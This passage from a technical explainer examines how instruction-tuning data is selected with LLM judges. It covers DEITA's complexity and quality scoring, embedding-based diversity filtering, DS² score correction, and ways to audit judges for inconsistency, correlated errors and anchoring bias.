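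To see whether the count matters, they built ten training sets of 6,000 examples, averaging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per example. MT-Bench scores rose overall with the number of tags, although small differences had no clear effect. All ten sets beat a random one, but the trend across the ten is better evidence about complexity, because each of them covered every tag in the pool and the random set covered only 71.9%.

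In DEITA's experiments, tag counting did almost as well as the complexity scorer on the richer pool (6.18 against 6.27) but only about as well as random selection on the poorer one (4.98 against 4.93). A likely reason is that Lu and colleagues count tags over a whole conversation. Their selected set averaged 16.6 tags per example, and a long exchange is more likely to contain that many intentions than one elaborate request is. The richer pool has many long exchanges, while 90% of the poorer pool comes from Alpaca, Dolly and FLAN, which mostly have a single instruction per example.

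The small tagger may also be weak. Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tags to Trees*, tested it on 100 instructions, and GPT-4.1 judged only 25% of its tags correct, against 82% for their own tagger, built from Qwen3-8B, a newer open model. They designed the test themselves and their tagger aims for more specific tags, so the gap may overstate its advantage. Still, in an earlier test of ChatGPT's own tags, GPT-4 found every tag correct for 96% of the instructions it checked. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the judge's accuracy can be lost when a small model learns to imitate it.

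### Long conversations get high scores

DEITA has the same trouble with conversations. It scores each turn separately and adds the scores up:

c(x) = Σₜ f(Iₜ)

A single instruction can score at most 6, so a conversation of seven trivial turns, each with the lowest score of 1, totals 7 and outranks any one-instruction example in the pool, however demanding.

This could affect the results because MT-Bench consists of conversations, so a model trained on more conversations could score higher even if the instructions were no more complex. LIMA's replies in conversation improved sharply after its developers added just 30 examples. Even in the poorer pool, OpenAssistant supplies 10,000 examples, more than the 6,000 to be selected. Liu and colleagues don't break down the selected sets by number of turns or compare the sum with an average, so the size of the effect is unknown.

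Dividing a conversation's total score by its number of turns would remove the advantage of longer conversations, but a closing "thanks" would then lower the score of an otherwise demanding conversation. Using only the highest-scoring turn avoids that problem but ignores the rest of the conversation. It is probably safest to rank conversations and single pairs separately and decide in advance how many of each to keep.

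### What a scorer can learn from Alpaca

The trained scorers learn from 2,000 Alpaca pairs and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. In that data, complex instructions are usually long and written in ChatGPT's most elaborate style. Real instructions can be difficult in other ways. A six-word request for a mathematical proof may be much harder than the 76-word birthday wish, and the training data may contain few examples like it.

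The scores are also relative, because ChatGPT ranks each instruction against its own rewrites. The original therefore tends to score near the bottom, whether it is easy or hard. The original birthday wish got a 1, and a request to rate a pizzeria got a 2. If one of the 2,000 originals had been a hard proof, it would also have scored low against its five harder rewrites, and the scorer would have learned a low score for a hard instruction. Adding a few fixed reference instructions to every comparison would give the scores a common scale.

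DEITA's tests don't rigorously check any of this, because both pools resemble the scorers' training data. Alpaca makes up half of the poorer pool, and WizardLM makes up nearly half of the richer one. WizardLM's developers made it by applying the same kind of rewriting to instructions from Alpaca and ShareGPT, so a scorer that has learned to recognise heavily rewritten instructions should do well there.

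Later experience outside DEITA is mixed. Niu and colleagues got good results from the same two scorers in a method of their own, which weights each example by a mixture of its quality and complexity scores:

s = α · quality + (1 − α) · complexity

The best average result came from α = 1, which ignores complexity. A mixture with 20% complexity did better on difficult reasoning tests and on MT-Bench. The quality score seems more useful in general, and the complexity score may help when a developer wants a model for harder problems. In the same experiments, though, the complete DEITA method scored slightly below random selection on average.

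### Scorers with newer judges

DEITA used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT as its judge, and the DEITA scorers are still in use. OpenDCAI's *DeitaComplexitySampleEvaluator* (2025), part of a toolkit for preparing training data, runs the original complexity model with a default limit of 512 tokens. This limit is ample for an Alpaca instruction but too short for an instruction that includes a long document.

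Newer projects have kept the trained scorer more often than the comparison. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese models, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 500,000 interactions annotated by a language model to predict a quality score from 1 to 5. DEITA's quality scorer was trained on 12,000 scored responses, all derived from the same 2,000 pairs. The Tucano scorer accepts up to 6,032 tokens. A second version writes a reason along with its score, which makes it slower but easier to check.

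A developer may not need to train a scorer. The pipeline in *FineInstructions* (2026) filters machine-written pairs with Flow Judge, a ready-made 3.8-billion-parameter model that learned from a larger one. Flow Judge rates each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score at least 4. To get a 5, a response has to answer the question without vague, repetitive or unnecessary content. The padded answer about the book would lose points on that rubric, whereas DEITA's comparison rewarded it. But this is direct rating again, and a five-point scale with a fixed cutoff brings back the problem of ties.

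Cheaper judges have also weakened the original reason for training a scorer. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini directly rate about 300,000 examples, the size of DEITA's richer pool, one at a time.

DataMaster, the system described in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), uses a different form of comparison. A language model reads the developer's goal and a sample of the data, then writes a weighted rubric for the task. It might give the most weight to factual correctness for a knowledge task and to sound logic for a reasoning task. The model then scores the candidates in batches, seeing all the examples in a batch at once. Because these are different examples competing for places in the training set, the comparison is closer to the developer's actual decision than DEITA's comparison of one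 example with its own rewrites. A mediocre example may still get a generous score because the rest of its batch is worse. The shared rubric should limit this, and averaging each example's scores over several reshuffled batches would limit it further.

*DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for preparing training data, points out that developers usually validate scorers like these on a single base model and a single domain. The evidence that comparison itself beats direct rating is even narrower. It comes mainly from DEITA's 50,000-pair experiments with a judge from 2023, and a current judge might separate pairs well enough without comparing them. The experiment would be easy to repeat, because Argilla's *complexity scorer* provides DEITA's comparison prompt and works with any language model and any number of instructions. A developer repeating it should draw the 2,000 starting pairs from the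 pool that needs filtering rather than from Alpaca.

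## Turning scores into a training set

Once every pair has a score, a developer has to decide how many pairs to keep, which tied pairs to prefer, how to combine a quality score with a complexity score, and how to handle near-duplicates.

### Thresholds, budgets and ties

With a threshold like the one in AlpaGasus, the size of the training set depends on the scores. Selecting a fixed number of pairs instead makes the training cost predictable and a fair test easier to plan, since the controls need the same number of pairs. But if only 4,000 pairs in the pool are good, a set of 6,000 will include 2,000 poor ones. A developer can also set a minimum score and accept a smaller set if too few pairs meet it.

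With whole-number scores, the budget usually runs out partway through a large group of tied pairs. Unless the developer chooses a tie-breaking rule, the order of the file may determine which of them are kept. Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, a free reimplementation of DEITA's selection step, sorts with Python's standard function, which leaves tied items in their original order. If the pool file lists Alpaca before Dolly, Alpaca's pairs come first in every tie. Shuffling the pool before sorting removes this bias, and recording the random seed lets others reproduce the set.

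A second score also breaks some ties, but many can remain. Two whole-number scores from 1 to 6 have only 18 possible products, so in a pool of 300,000 examples, more than 16,000 must share at least one product. DEITA mostly avoids ties because its trained scorers give fractional scores. Argilla's tutorial filters on ChatGPT's whole-number scores, so a developer who follows it should expect many ties.

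### Combining complexity and quality

DEITA multiplies the complexity score c by the quality score q:

s = c · q

Liu and colleagues chose the product for its simplicity. The product also favors pairs that do reasonably well on both scores. A pair with two 4s gets 16, while a pair with a 2 and a 6 gets 12, although both add up to 8. This seems sensible because a hard instruction with a bad answer teaches the model the wrong thing, and a perfect answer to a trivial instruction probably teaches it little.

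Multiplying complexity by quality makes the ranking depend on where each scale starts. Suppose one pair has complexity 6 and quality 3, and another has complexity 3 and quality 6. Both score 18. If a more generous scorer adds one point to every complexity score, the first pair gets 21 and the second gets 24, though the pairs themselves are the same. Doubling every complexity score would not change the ranking. With a weighted average, like the one Niu and colleagues used, adding a point to every score doesn't change the ranking, but stretching one scale can. A developer who switches to a new scorer should therefore check the range of its scores before reusing either formula.

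Missing scores can also distort the ranking. When one score is missing, Argilla's code logs a warning and uses the other score alone. A pair with complexity 6 and no quality score then gets 6 and ranks below a mediocre pair with two 3s, which gets 9 (3 × 3). It's better to score such a pair again or remove it.

### DEITA's selection algorithm

To find near-duplicates, DEITA uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and similar texts tend to get similar lists. If e(x) is the embedding of pair x, the cosine similarity of two pairs is

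sim(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

The cosine similarity sim(x, y) equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. Cosine distance is 1 − sim(x, y), so near-copies have a low distance. DEITA computes its embeddings with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

The whole algorithm has five steps:

1. Multiply each pair's two scores and sort the pool from the highest product to the lowest.
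2. Start with an empty set S.
3. Take the next pair x and find the pair in S that is most similar to it.
4. Add x to S if that similarity is below 0.9. Otherwise skip x.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until S reaches the budget or the pool runs out.

After the first pair, which always gets in, the test for adding x is

max sim(x, y) < 0.9, over all y ∈ S

Because the best-scoring pairs go first, the better of two near-copies survives.

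Liu and colleagues instead define d as the cosine distance between a pair and its nearest neighbor in S, and add the pair if d < 0.9. If d were really a distance, this rule would keep near-copies and skip the pairs least like those already in S. It might also never select a first pair, because the distance to an empty set is usually defined as infinite. The rule works if d is a similarity, so the word "distance" is almost certainly the mistake.

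The usage instructions in the team's code repository, hkust-nlp's *Deita* (2023), don't settle the matter, since they give only a default threshold of 0.9 and a metric called "cosine." But Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested the filter in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* and describe it as choosing pairs whose similarity to everything already selected is below a threshold.

Argilla kept the word "distance" and reversed the inequality, so its code keeps a pair if the distance is at least 0.9. That corrects the direction of the comparison but not the threshold, because a distance of 0.9 means a similarity of only 0.1. In random samples from the datasets in DEITA's richer pool, Yang and colleagues found an average distance between pairs of 0.63 with embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B and 0.23 with embeddings from Qwen-2.5-7B. With embeddings like these, hardly any pair would be 0.9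 away from its nearest neighbor, so the default setting would return an almost empty training set. Argilla's tutorial sets the threshold to 0.04.

### A pool of six pairs

Suppose a developer has six pairs and can keep only three. B is a near-copy of A, and the other four are quite different from one another.

| Pair | Complexity | Quality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| B (near-copy of A) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
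| C | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Ranking by quality alone selects D, F and either A or B. F is selected because its answer is excellent, even though its instruction is easy. Ranking by the product selects either C or D along with A and B, which are effectively the same example but take up two of the three places.

With the diversity filter, the developer goes down the same ranking but skips near-copies. If A comes before B in the file, the developer picks A, skips B because it is too similar to A, and fills the remaining places with C and D.

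Argilla's version would choose C, D and E because it measures each pair's distance to its nearest neighbor in the whole pool rather than in the selected set. A and B are each other's nearest neighbors, and one is a copy of the other, so the code rejects both, including the best example in the pool.

Removing near-duplicates before this step avoids the problem. A filter from OpenDCAI drops a text if its similarity to an earlier one is 0.95 or more. In its example, it keeps "The weather is sunny today" and drops "Today the weather is sunny." Because the first copy is kept, the developer should sort the pool by score, highest first, before running a filter like this.

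### Does the diversity filter help?

Liu and colleagues tested the filter separately from the scores. They first narrowed each pool to pairs with roughly average combined scores, so that no method would have an advantage from selecting better pairs. Then they used each of three methods to choose 6,000 pairs, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each set, and evaluated the resulting models on MT-Bench. The tag method, from Lu and colleagues, adds an example only if it has at least one tag that the selected set lacks.

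| How the 6,000 pairs were chosen | Richer pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| New tags | 6.10 | 4.46 |
| DEITA's diversity filter | 6.17 | 4.68 |

The filter beat random selection by about a third of a point on both pools, but the random baseline differed by more than that between experiments. In the tests of the individual scores, 6,000 random pairs from the full poorer pool gave 4.93, compared with 4.34 for the random baseline here. Narrowing the pool may explain some of the drop, and ordinary variation between runs the rest.

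DEITA's filter did not help consistently when Yang and colleagues tested it on newer models. They took about 396,000 examples from the same three sources as DEITA's richer pool, after removing those shorter than 256 tokens, and selected 10,000 without quality scores. They also tried two methods that need no similarity cutoff. K-center repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything selected so far. K-means divides the pool into clusters of similar examples and draws the same number from each.

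The table combines their scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, rescaled so that the two benchmarks count equally. The figures are best compared within a column.

| Selection method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| DEITA's filter | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| K-center | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| K-means | 1.32 | 1.06 |

DEITA's filter did worse than random selection on LLaMA-3 and clearly better on Qwen. K-center and K-means beat random selection on both, though only slightly on LLaMA-3. Each method's result is an average of about three runs on LLaMA-3 and two on Qwen, so these figures are steadier than most in this field.

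Heavy redundancy did serious harm. On LLaMA-3, a set of 100 different pairs, each repeated 100 times, scored −1.35. But a random 10,000 from a large, mixed pool probably contains few close copies, so a diversity filter has less to fix. The filter should matter more after scoring, because near-copies tend to get similar scores and end up together at the top of the ranking, but neither experiment tests this.

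A fixed cutoff may also remove useful pairs. Two algebra problems can look almost the same to an embedding model and still require different steps. Yang and colleagues argue that subjects like maths and code pack more information into a small region of the embedding space. Their own method, NovelSelect, repeatedly adds the pair with the highest novelty:

v(x) = Σ w(x, y) · σ(y)^0.5 · d(x, y), over all y ∈ S

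Here d is a true distance, and w is 1 for the selected pair closest to x, 1/2 for the next closest, and so on. The density term σ(y) is larger where the pool is crowded, so a small difference between two algebra problems counts for more. NovelSelect scored 1.55 on LLaMA-3, against 1.20 for random selection. The researchers say a developer could add quality scores to v, but they didn't test this.

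The right cutoff depends on the embedding model. When running DEITA's filter, Yang and colleagues used 0.3 for LLaMA-3 and 0.1 for Qwen. (Their appendix calls these values similarities, but the sets they selected make sense only if the values are minimum distances.) Liu and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.8 to 0.9 and found that LLaMA's embeddings worked well throughout, while results with E5-Large-V2, a model built for comparing sentences, fell sharply as the cutoff changed. They suggest that embeddings from the model being fine-tuned capture something useful about training. Another possible explanation is that the same cutoff removes far more pairs with one model than with another. The easiest precaution is to read a few dozen of the pairs the filter skips and check that they are near-copies.

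### The final models

For the full method, Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from the richer pool and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

| Selection method | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91% |
| AlpaGasus, from 50,000 pairs | 6,000 | 5.61 | 71.21% |
| Tag-based method (Lu and colleagues) | 6,000 | 6.09 | 72.80% |
| DEITA | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08% |

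DEITA beat random selection by 0.62 points on MT-Bench. The comparison with AlpaGasus is less fair because AlpaGasus selected from only a random sample of 50,000 examples.

Most of DEITA's gain seems to come from having a usable score at all. Selecting the 6,000 examples with the highest complexity scores from the same pool, with no quality score or diversity filter, had already reached 6.27. Multiplying by the quality score and filtering for diversity together added 0.19. GPT-4's grades for a single model have varied by 0.11 when the grading was repeated, so the added steps may help, but one run isn't enough to show that they do.

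DEITA's lead over random selection was larger with a newer base model. LLaMA-2 13B scored 6.79 when fine-tuned on 10,000 DEITA pairs and 5.78 when fine-tuned on 10,000 random ones. Mistral-7B, a newer and stronger model, scored 7.32 and 5.89.

Human graders saw a smaller difference. Four of the team's colleagues compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The DEITA model won 34% of the comparisons against the random control, tied 43% and lost 23%. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance almost one time in five. The human results favor the same model as GPT-4's grades, but they are weak evidence by themselves.

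### Where random selection wins

Liu and colleagues also used four multiple-choice tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The tests were MMLU, ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common misconceptions). The table shows DEITA's lead, in points, over 10,000 random examples. The DEITA set had 10,000 examples for the two LLaMA models and 6,000 for Mistral.

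| Base model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 13B | +3.67 | +2.06 | +13.25 | −2.41 | +4.13 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | −2.65 | −1.61 | +0.11 | +9.73 | +1.39 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.38 | +1.13 | +3.17 | +6.23 | +3.22 |

DEITA has a higher average than random selection on every base model, but random selection scores higher in three of the twelve individual comparisons. On LLaMA-2, random selection scores higher on ARC and HellaSwag and almost ties on MMLU, so DEITA's higher average there depends entirely on TruthfulQA.

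The 13-point gain on MMLU looks suspicious. LLaMA-1 reaches 60.60, while the newer LLaMA-2 reaches only 55.33 after training on the same number of DEITA pairs. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples shouldn't raise a knowledge test score this much. The selected examples might resemble the test questions, or the evaluation might contain an error. Without that result, DEITA's average lead on LLaMA-1 would be about one point.

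### How many pairs to keep

Liu and colleagues then varied the number of examples they selected. A model trained on about 3,000 examples chosen by DEITA matched the MT-Bench score of one trained on the full 300,000. As they selected more examples, the score rose for a while and eventually fell, which they take as a sign that even a good pool contains a limited amount of useful data.

That is plausible, though some of the fall is unavoidable. As the budget approaches the size of the pool, every selection method chooses nearly the same training set, so any method that beats the full pool with a small budget must lose its lead as the budget grows. If the team fixed the number of passes through the data, the larger sets also meant many more training updates, and too much training could lower the score even if the extra examples were good.

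The best number of examples also depends on the benchmark. Going from 6,000 to 10,000 examples raised the MT-Bench score by 0.10 to 0.14 on all three base models, but on Mistral the leaderboard average that hkust-nlp reports fell from 64.94 to 64.00. Training on a few thousand examples takes little enough compute that a developer can try several sizes and compare each with a random sample of the same size.

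## Checking the scores for errors

A judge can classify most pairs correctly and still select many poor ones. Suppose a pool of 1,000 pairs contains 200 good ones, and the judge passes 80% of the good pairs and 10% of the poor ones. It then selects 160 good pairs and 80 poor ones, so a third of the selected set is poor even though the judge classified 88% of the pool correctly.

The filtered set is still much better than a random one, which would be 80% poor. A developer can improve it most by rejecting more of the poor pairs. If the judge passed every good pair, the poor share would fall only from 33% to 29%. If it passed 5% of the poor pairs instead of 10%, the share would fall to 20%.

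### Estimating errors without true scores

A judge is needed because nobody has true scores for the whole pool. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces DS², a method that tries to estimate how often a judge is wrong by using the judge's own scores.

Researchers had GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, rate the same 300,000 instruction-response pairs from FLAN, WizardLM, Alpaca, OpenAssistant and Dolly. The prompt asked each judge to assess rarity, complexity and informativeness, then give an overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers compressed to a 0–5 scale. The two open models gave a 3 to a large share of the pool, while GPT-4o-mini spread its scores more widely. The judges can't all be right, but a developer can't tell from the difference which one is wrong, or how often.

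DS² describes a judge's errors with a score transition matrix T:

Tᵢⱼ = P(the judge gives j | the true score is i)

With six possible scores, T is a 6 × 6 table. The entry in the row for 2 and the column for 3 is the chance that a pair deserving a 2 gets a 3. For a perfect judge, T has 1s along the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

To estimate T, the method assumes that a pair and its two nearest neighbours in embedding space deserve the same score. It can then treat the judge's three scores as repeated ratings of one item, which agree less often when the judge is noisier.

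The mathematics is easiest with only two scores, good and poor. Let g be the share of pairs that are truly good, a the chance that the judge passes a good pair, and b the chance that it passes a poor one. Then

P(a pair passes) = g·a + (1 − g)·b

P(a pair and one neighbour both pass) = g·a² + (1 − g)·b²

P(a pair and both neighbours pass) = g·a³ + (1 − g)·b³

The equations contain squares and cubes because the method also assumes that the judge's errors on neighbouring pairs are independent. A developer can find the left-hand sides by counting, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. For the judge in the opening example, the percentages would be 24%, 13.6% and 10.32%. The only solution in which the judge passes good pairs more often than poor ones is g = 0.2, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, which matches the example's starting values. The same idea works with six scores but requires many more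 equations.

By this estimate, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were between adjacent scores, while the two open models made more errors and larger ones.

Bayes' rule then gives the number of misrated pairs at each score. If the judge gave the score i to Nᵢ pairs, the number that deserved something else is about

Nᵢ × (1 − P(rated i | truly i) · P(truly i) / P(rated i))

In the example, the judge rated 240 pairs as good, and 240 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.24) = 80 of them are poor. This matches the earlier count and requires no labeling.

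### Correcting the scores

The formula estimates how many pairs are misrated, but not which ones. To find them, DS² ranks all the pairs with a given score by how well that score matches their neighbours' scores. It treats the worst matches as misrated, up to the estimated number, and gives each one the score its neighbours suggest.

Correcting a pair's score using its neighbours' scores can easily go wrong at the top of the scale. Because 3 is such a common score, many pairs with a 5 have neighbours with a 3, and a simple correction would lower the best pairs' scores to the middle of the scale. Pang and colleagues therefore limit the changes with a confidence threshold. Even so, the correction left fewer top-rated pairs and many more 3s.

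DS² also gives each pair a rarity score, based on how far its embedding is from those of its nearest neighbours. It selects pairs with a corrected score of 5 first, then the 4s, and so on until it reaches the target number of pairs. Within each score, it takes the rarest pairs first.

Rarity alone does not reliably predict which pairs are better for fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues took the 10,000 rarest and the 10,000 least rare pairs from each of three datasets and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on each set. The rarest pairs gave a better average result for FLAN (46.3 against 43.9) but a worse one for WizardLM (42.4 against 43.5) and Alpaca (41.7 against 44.0).

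### How much the correction helped

For the main test, the team selected 10,000 pairs and fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on them. They averaged the model's scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA, BBH, GSM (school maths problems) and TydiQA (questions in nine languages). Fine-tuning on the full pool of 300,000 pairs gave an average of 57.7, and fine-tuning on 10,000 random pairs gave 57.4.

| Selection method | LLaMA as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Mistral as judge |
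|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| DEITA | 56.6 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| DS² without correction | 59.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| DS² with correction | 60.2 | 61.4 | 61.1 |

All four rows use scores from the DS² prompt, so the DEITA row tests only how DEITA selects pairs, without the rewriting and comparative scoring that were its main idea.

DS² beat both the full pool and random selection with every judge, but the correction accounts for less than half of its lead. The uncorrected version was already 1.8 to 3.3 points ahead of random selection, and correcting the scores added 0.4 to 1.2 points.

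Even the 1.2-point gain with GPT-4o-mini as judge is less reliable than it looks. It comes almost entirely from GSM, where the score rose from 62.0 to 67.5, which is 11 more correct answers on a test of only 200 questions. The other four tests improved by an average of 0.15 points. With Mistral as judge, the correction lowered GSM by 5 points and raised TruthfulQA by 5.7. Changes this large, in different directions for different judges, look more like ordinary variation between runs than a real effect on maths or truthfulness.

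How often the correction helped is better evidence. Pang and colleagues repeated the test by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, for a total of nine combinations of judge and fine-tuned model. The correction raised the average in eight of them and left it unchanged in the ninth. It also helped in 10 of 12 cases when they applied it to AlpaGasus and DEITA. These 21 results aren't independent, because the runs share tests and models, but a useless correction would probably have helped less often. The effect seems to be real and, on average, smaller than one point.

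The advantage over the full pool is less consistent. On Mistral-7B, DS² scored between 51.1 and 52.0, against 50.6 for the full pool. On LLaMA-2-7B, it scored between 36.6 and 38.0, and the full pool scored 38.0.

### When similar pairs deserve different scores

The pool contains three pairs with nearly identical answers to a request for three applications of artificial intelligence. GPT-4o-mini rated the pairs 4, 3 and 1. A comparison with neighbours should remove this kind of noise.

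Another pair in the pool asks for 15% of 500 and gives the answer 75. If the pool also held a copy with the answer 85, the two would be close neighbours, though only one would be right. Suppose the judge correctly gave the copy a low score. Its neighbours' higher scores would then count as evidence that the low score was an error, and the correction might wrongly raise it.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one word can reverse a text's meaning. They argue that correctness has less influence on the score because their prompt covers rarity, complexity and informativeness, and that averaging over the whole pool can offset some such cases. The first argument does not help a developer who wants to use the scores to remove wrong answers.

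In the paper's own examples, correction lowered the scores of some correct responses. In one pair, the question is whether a claim about an island society follows from a passage, and the response correctly chooses "it is not possible to tell." GPT-4o-mini gave it a 5, and the correction lowered it to 0. Another response correctly identifies a text as French, and its score fell from 5 to 1. These pairs may be too dull to be worth training on, but a low corrected score isn't a reliable sign that the answer is wrong.

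To support their assumption, the researchers report that the correction brought neighbours' scores closer together. With LLaMA as judge, the share of pairs whose scores differed from their neighbours' by an average of one point or less rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. But the correction replaces scores that disagree with their neighbours', so this share would rise whether or not similar pairs deserve similar scores.

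The assumption of independent errors is just as important. Suppose the judge in the opening example made the same mistake on every pair in a group of neighbours. All three counts would then be 24%, and the equations would imply that the judge never errs and that 24% of the pool is good. The estimate therefore leaves out any consistent error, including a general preference for long answers.

A judge's ignorance is likely to produce consistent errors. One misrated pair in the paper asks which part of Donald Trump a gunshot injured in 2024, and the response is that he has not been shot. The OpenAI judge gave this a 5. A person gave it a 1, because the bullet hit his ear. The judge's training data probably ended before the shooting, in which case it would pass the same false answer every time and might reject the true one. (The paper lists this pair among the errors that the algorithm detected,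 but the datasets in the pool came out in 2023, so it isn't clear where the pair came from.)

### Rating the same pairs again

A developer can check the scores by sending a few hundred pairs to the same judge again. If many scores change, the choice between a 4 and a 4.5 is partly luck, and averaging several ratings will help. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases.

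A judge can give an answer the same score every time and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but their correlations with the average score from nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very small model, so the judges may have had mostly weak answers to tell apart. Stronger judges would probably do better, but a developer can't tell whether they do from repeated scores alone.

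*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the same limit in a larger experiment, in which 12 models graded student essays several times each. Averaging a judge's repeated scores made them steadier, but in most of the tests they were still less accurate than a second trained human rater's. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

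With a fixed budget, a judge's harshness is harmless only if it stays the same across the pool. Sunkavalli found that switching to another version of a model shifted its scores by up to 133 points. If a provider updated the judge halfway through a pool, pairs in one half could have an unfair advantage. To detect such a shift, the developer can rate the same small set of pairs at the start, middle and end of the job. In Sunkavalli's experiment, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100.

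### Using a second judge

When two judges disagree about a pair, at least one of them is wrong, so the pairs they disagree on are good ones to read first. Agreement is weaker evidence that a score is correct than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were all wrong on 29 of those, which should almost never happen if their errors are independent.

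The usual way to measure the overlap is the effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built on small open models were worth 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

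A second strong judge produces a shorter and more useful list of disagreements than a small model would, but it leaves more shared errors for people to find. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was just 0.07, but on the same items the small models were right 66% of the time and the three leading models 92%. Most of the disagreements with a small model would therefore be the small model's own mistakes.

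*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overlap partly to judges marking a wrong answer as correct when they would have given that answer themselves. A second judge whose training data ended at the same time would probably pass the claim about the shooting too.

Combining the judges' top-rated pairs doesn't solve this either. Pang and colleagues built a 10,000-pair set from pairs that their three judges had rated 5, topped up with pairs that all three had rated 4. LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on this set averaged 58.2, less than a point above random selection, and Mistral-7B scored slightly below random selection. The set also lacked the rarity ranking, so it isn't a direct test against DS².

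### Keeping the second rating blind

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that showing a second judge the first score and asking whether it is right pulls the new rating towards the old one. They had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had received an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4.

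Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when they saw a note giving an earlier score and the number of attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and its share of ratings at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. These drops in the share of passing ratings are large enough to change a training set. Because the note also gave the number of attempts, the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

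A second experiment used 222 business messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the labels when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. Showing a second judge the earlier score therefore does the most harm on the first judge's mistakes, where a second rating should be most useful.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score and, separately, to reason step by step. On the one text they used for this test, the instruction to ignore the score didn't reduce the drop, and step-by-step reasoning made it larger. The same instruction did help with labels on another set of messages, so its effect seems to depend on the task. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and safer. People are also prone to anchoring, so human checkers shouldn't see the judge's score until they have given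 their own.

### What people should read

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, describes an audit that a developer could copy. A second model re-judged 3,000 answers without seeing the first model's verdicts, and the two disagreed on 252. One of the researchers, also working blind, then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements, and weighted the two groups by how common each was in the full set.

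The first judge matched the human label 91.4% of the time. When the two judges disagreed, the human sided with the first in about three cases out of five. Together, these figures imply that more than half of the first judge's errors were on answers where the two judges agreed, so an audit that covered only the disagreements would have missed those errors.

The sample also has to include pairs that the judge rejected. Reading only the selected pairs would show the developer in the opening example that a third of them are poor, but not how many good pairs the filter threw away. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates to describe a judge. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of poor answers that it rejects. With both, a developer can work back from the share of the pool that the judge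 passed to the share that is really good:

share good = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the opening example, this is (0.24 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2. The two rates have to come from human labels. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 labels are enough to estimate the true share to within about five percentage points.

The same number of labels may give a much less precise estimate of how many good pairs a filter loses. If the developer reads 100 selected and 100 rejected pairs from the example, about 33 of the selected pairs will be poor and about 5 of the rejected pairs will be good. With a count of only 5, the true share of good pairs among those rejected could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, so the judge might be passing from 65% to 90% of the good pairs. If lost pairs matter, most of the extra reading should go to rejected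 pairs.

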